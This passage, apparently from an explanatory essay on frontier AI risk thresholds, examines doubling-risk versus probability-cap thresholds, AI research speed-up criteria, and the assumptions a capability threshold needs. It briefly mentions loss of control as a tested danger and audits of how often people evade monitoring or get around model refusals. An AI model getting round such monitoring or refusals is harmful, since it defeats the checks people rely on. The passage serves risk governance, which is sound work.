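Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot yet support a threshold. Cyber estimates can be checked against breach reports, but there is almost no record of sophisticated biological attacks. No existing test combines coverage of the whole attack, room for improvement and independent validation. They suggest a future threshold might apply when a simulation, built from expert estimates of AI's effect on the hardest physical stages, shows the chance of a successful attack doubling.

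A doubling of risk, however, differs from a probability cap because the starting risk determines whether the doubled risk exceeds the cap. Under a cap of 0.10%, doubling a risk of 0.0001% gives 0.0002%, which is far below the cap, but doubling a risk of 0.08% gives 0.16%, which is well above it. Nobody can measure the starting risk for biological attacks.

For AI that automates AI research, they set expected harm aside and propose a threshold of progress at five or more times the trend rate for at least three months. Three months at five times the trend rate would produce 15 months of normal progress, a gain of 12 months. Doubling the pace for a year, which is closer to Anthropic's wording, gives the same gain. In version 3.4, Anthropic adds that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI sped up research but overall progress stayed on trend because other sources of progress had slowed.

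### When a capability threshold works as a chance constraint

A capability threshold can keep the probability of catastrophe under a cap of 0.10% only if several assumptions hold:

- **Capability determines risk.** When risk grows with the number of users, as in the earlier example of a wider release, a capability threshold cannot limit it, because the model stays the same.
- **Tests find the model's full ability.** In the simulated network attack, raising the computing budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker who spends more than the testers may have a more capable model than the one they assessed.
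- **Safeguards reduce the risk enough.** If a model above the threshold would carry a 5% risk without safeguards, they have to remove 98% of it. Safeguards that remove 95% leave 0.25%.
- **The tested dangers make up nearly all of the risk.** OpenAI's governance framework covers cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A 0.04% risk from each could add up to 0.16%.
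- **Outside conditions stay about the same.** Cheaper laboratory equipment or better-organized criminals can raise the risk from a model that has not changed.

To show that a threshold meets these conditions, a developer would have to publish the cap and a risk model linking test scores to the probability of harm before seeing the scores. Others could then compare the risk model's predictions with the number of smaller incidents, since catastrophes are too rare to test them. If the risk model predicted 20 serious intrusions a year using AI models just below the threshold and investigators found 200, the threshold would be too high. Anterola and colleagues hope that incident reports under SB 53 and the EU AI Act will improve such estimates. Even then, someone would have to extrapolate from ordinary crimes to disasters, which raises the same doubts about rare probabilities.

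Safeguards are easier to measure. Auditors could record how often people pass identity checks with false documents, avoid monitoring, get around refusals or take over a trusted user's account. No public body can currently require these audits for a threshold shared by all companies.

Some questions would remain even with good measurements. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* asks how developers can tie their criteria for acceptable risk to actual harms and apply them consistently, and how they should weigh competing objectives when many effects are hard to quantify. It also asks how to combine different kinds of risk, and whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

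A cap on total risk partly answers the last question. If the cap is 0.10%, a 0.12% risk from cyberattacks alone rules out the model, because the total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Other industries sometimes accept a system that increases one risk if it reduces other risks by at least as much. A cap would allow this only if the total stayed below 0.10%. Developers that judge each danger separately do not calculate that total.
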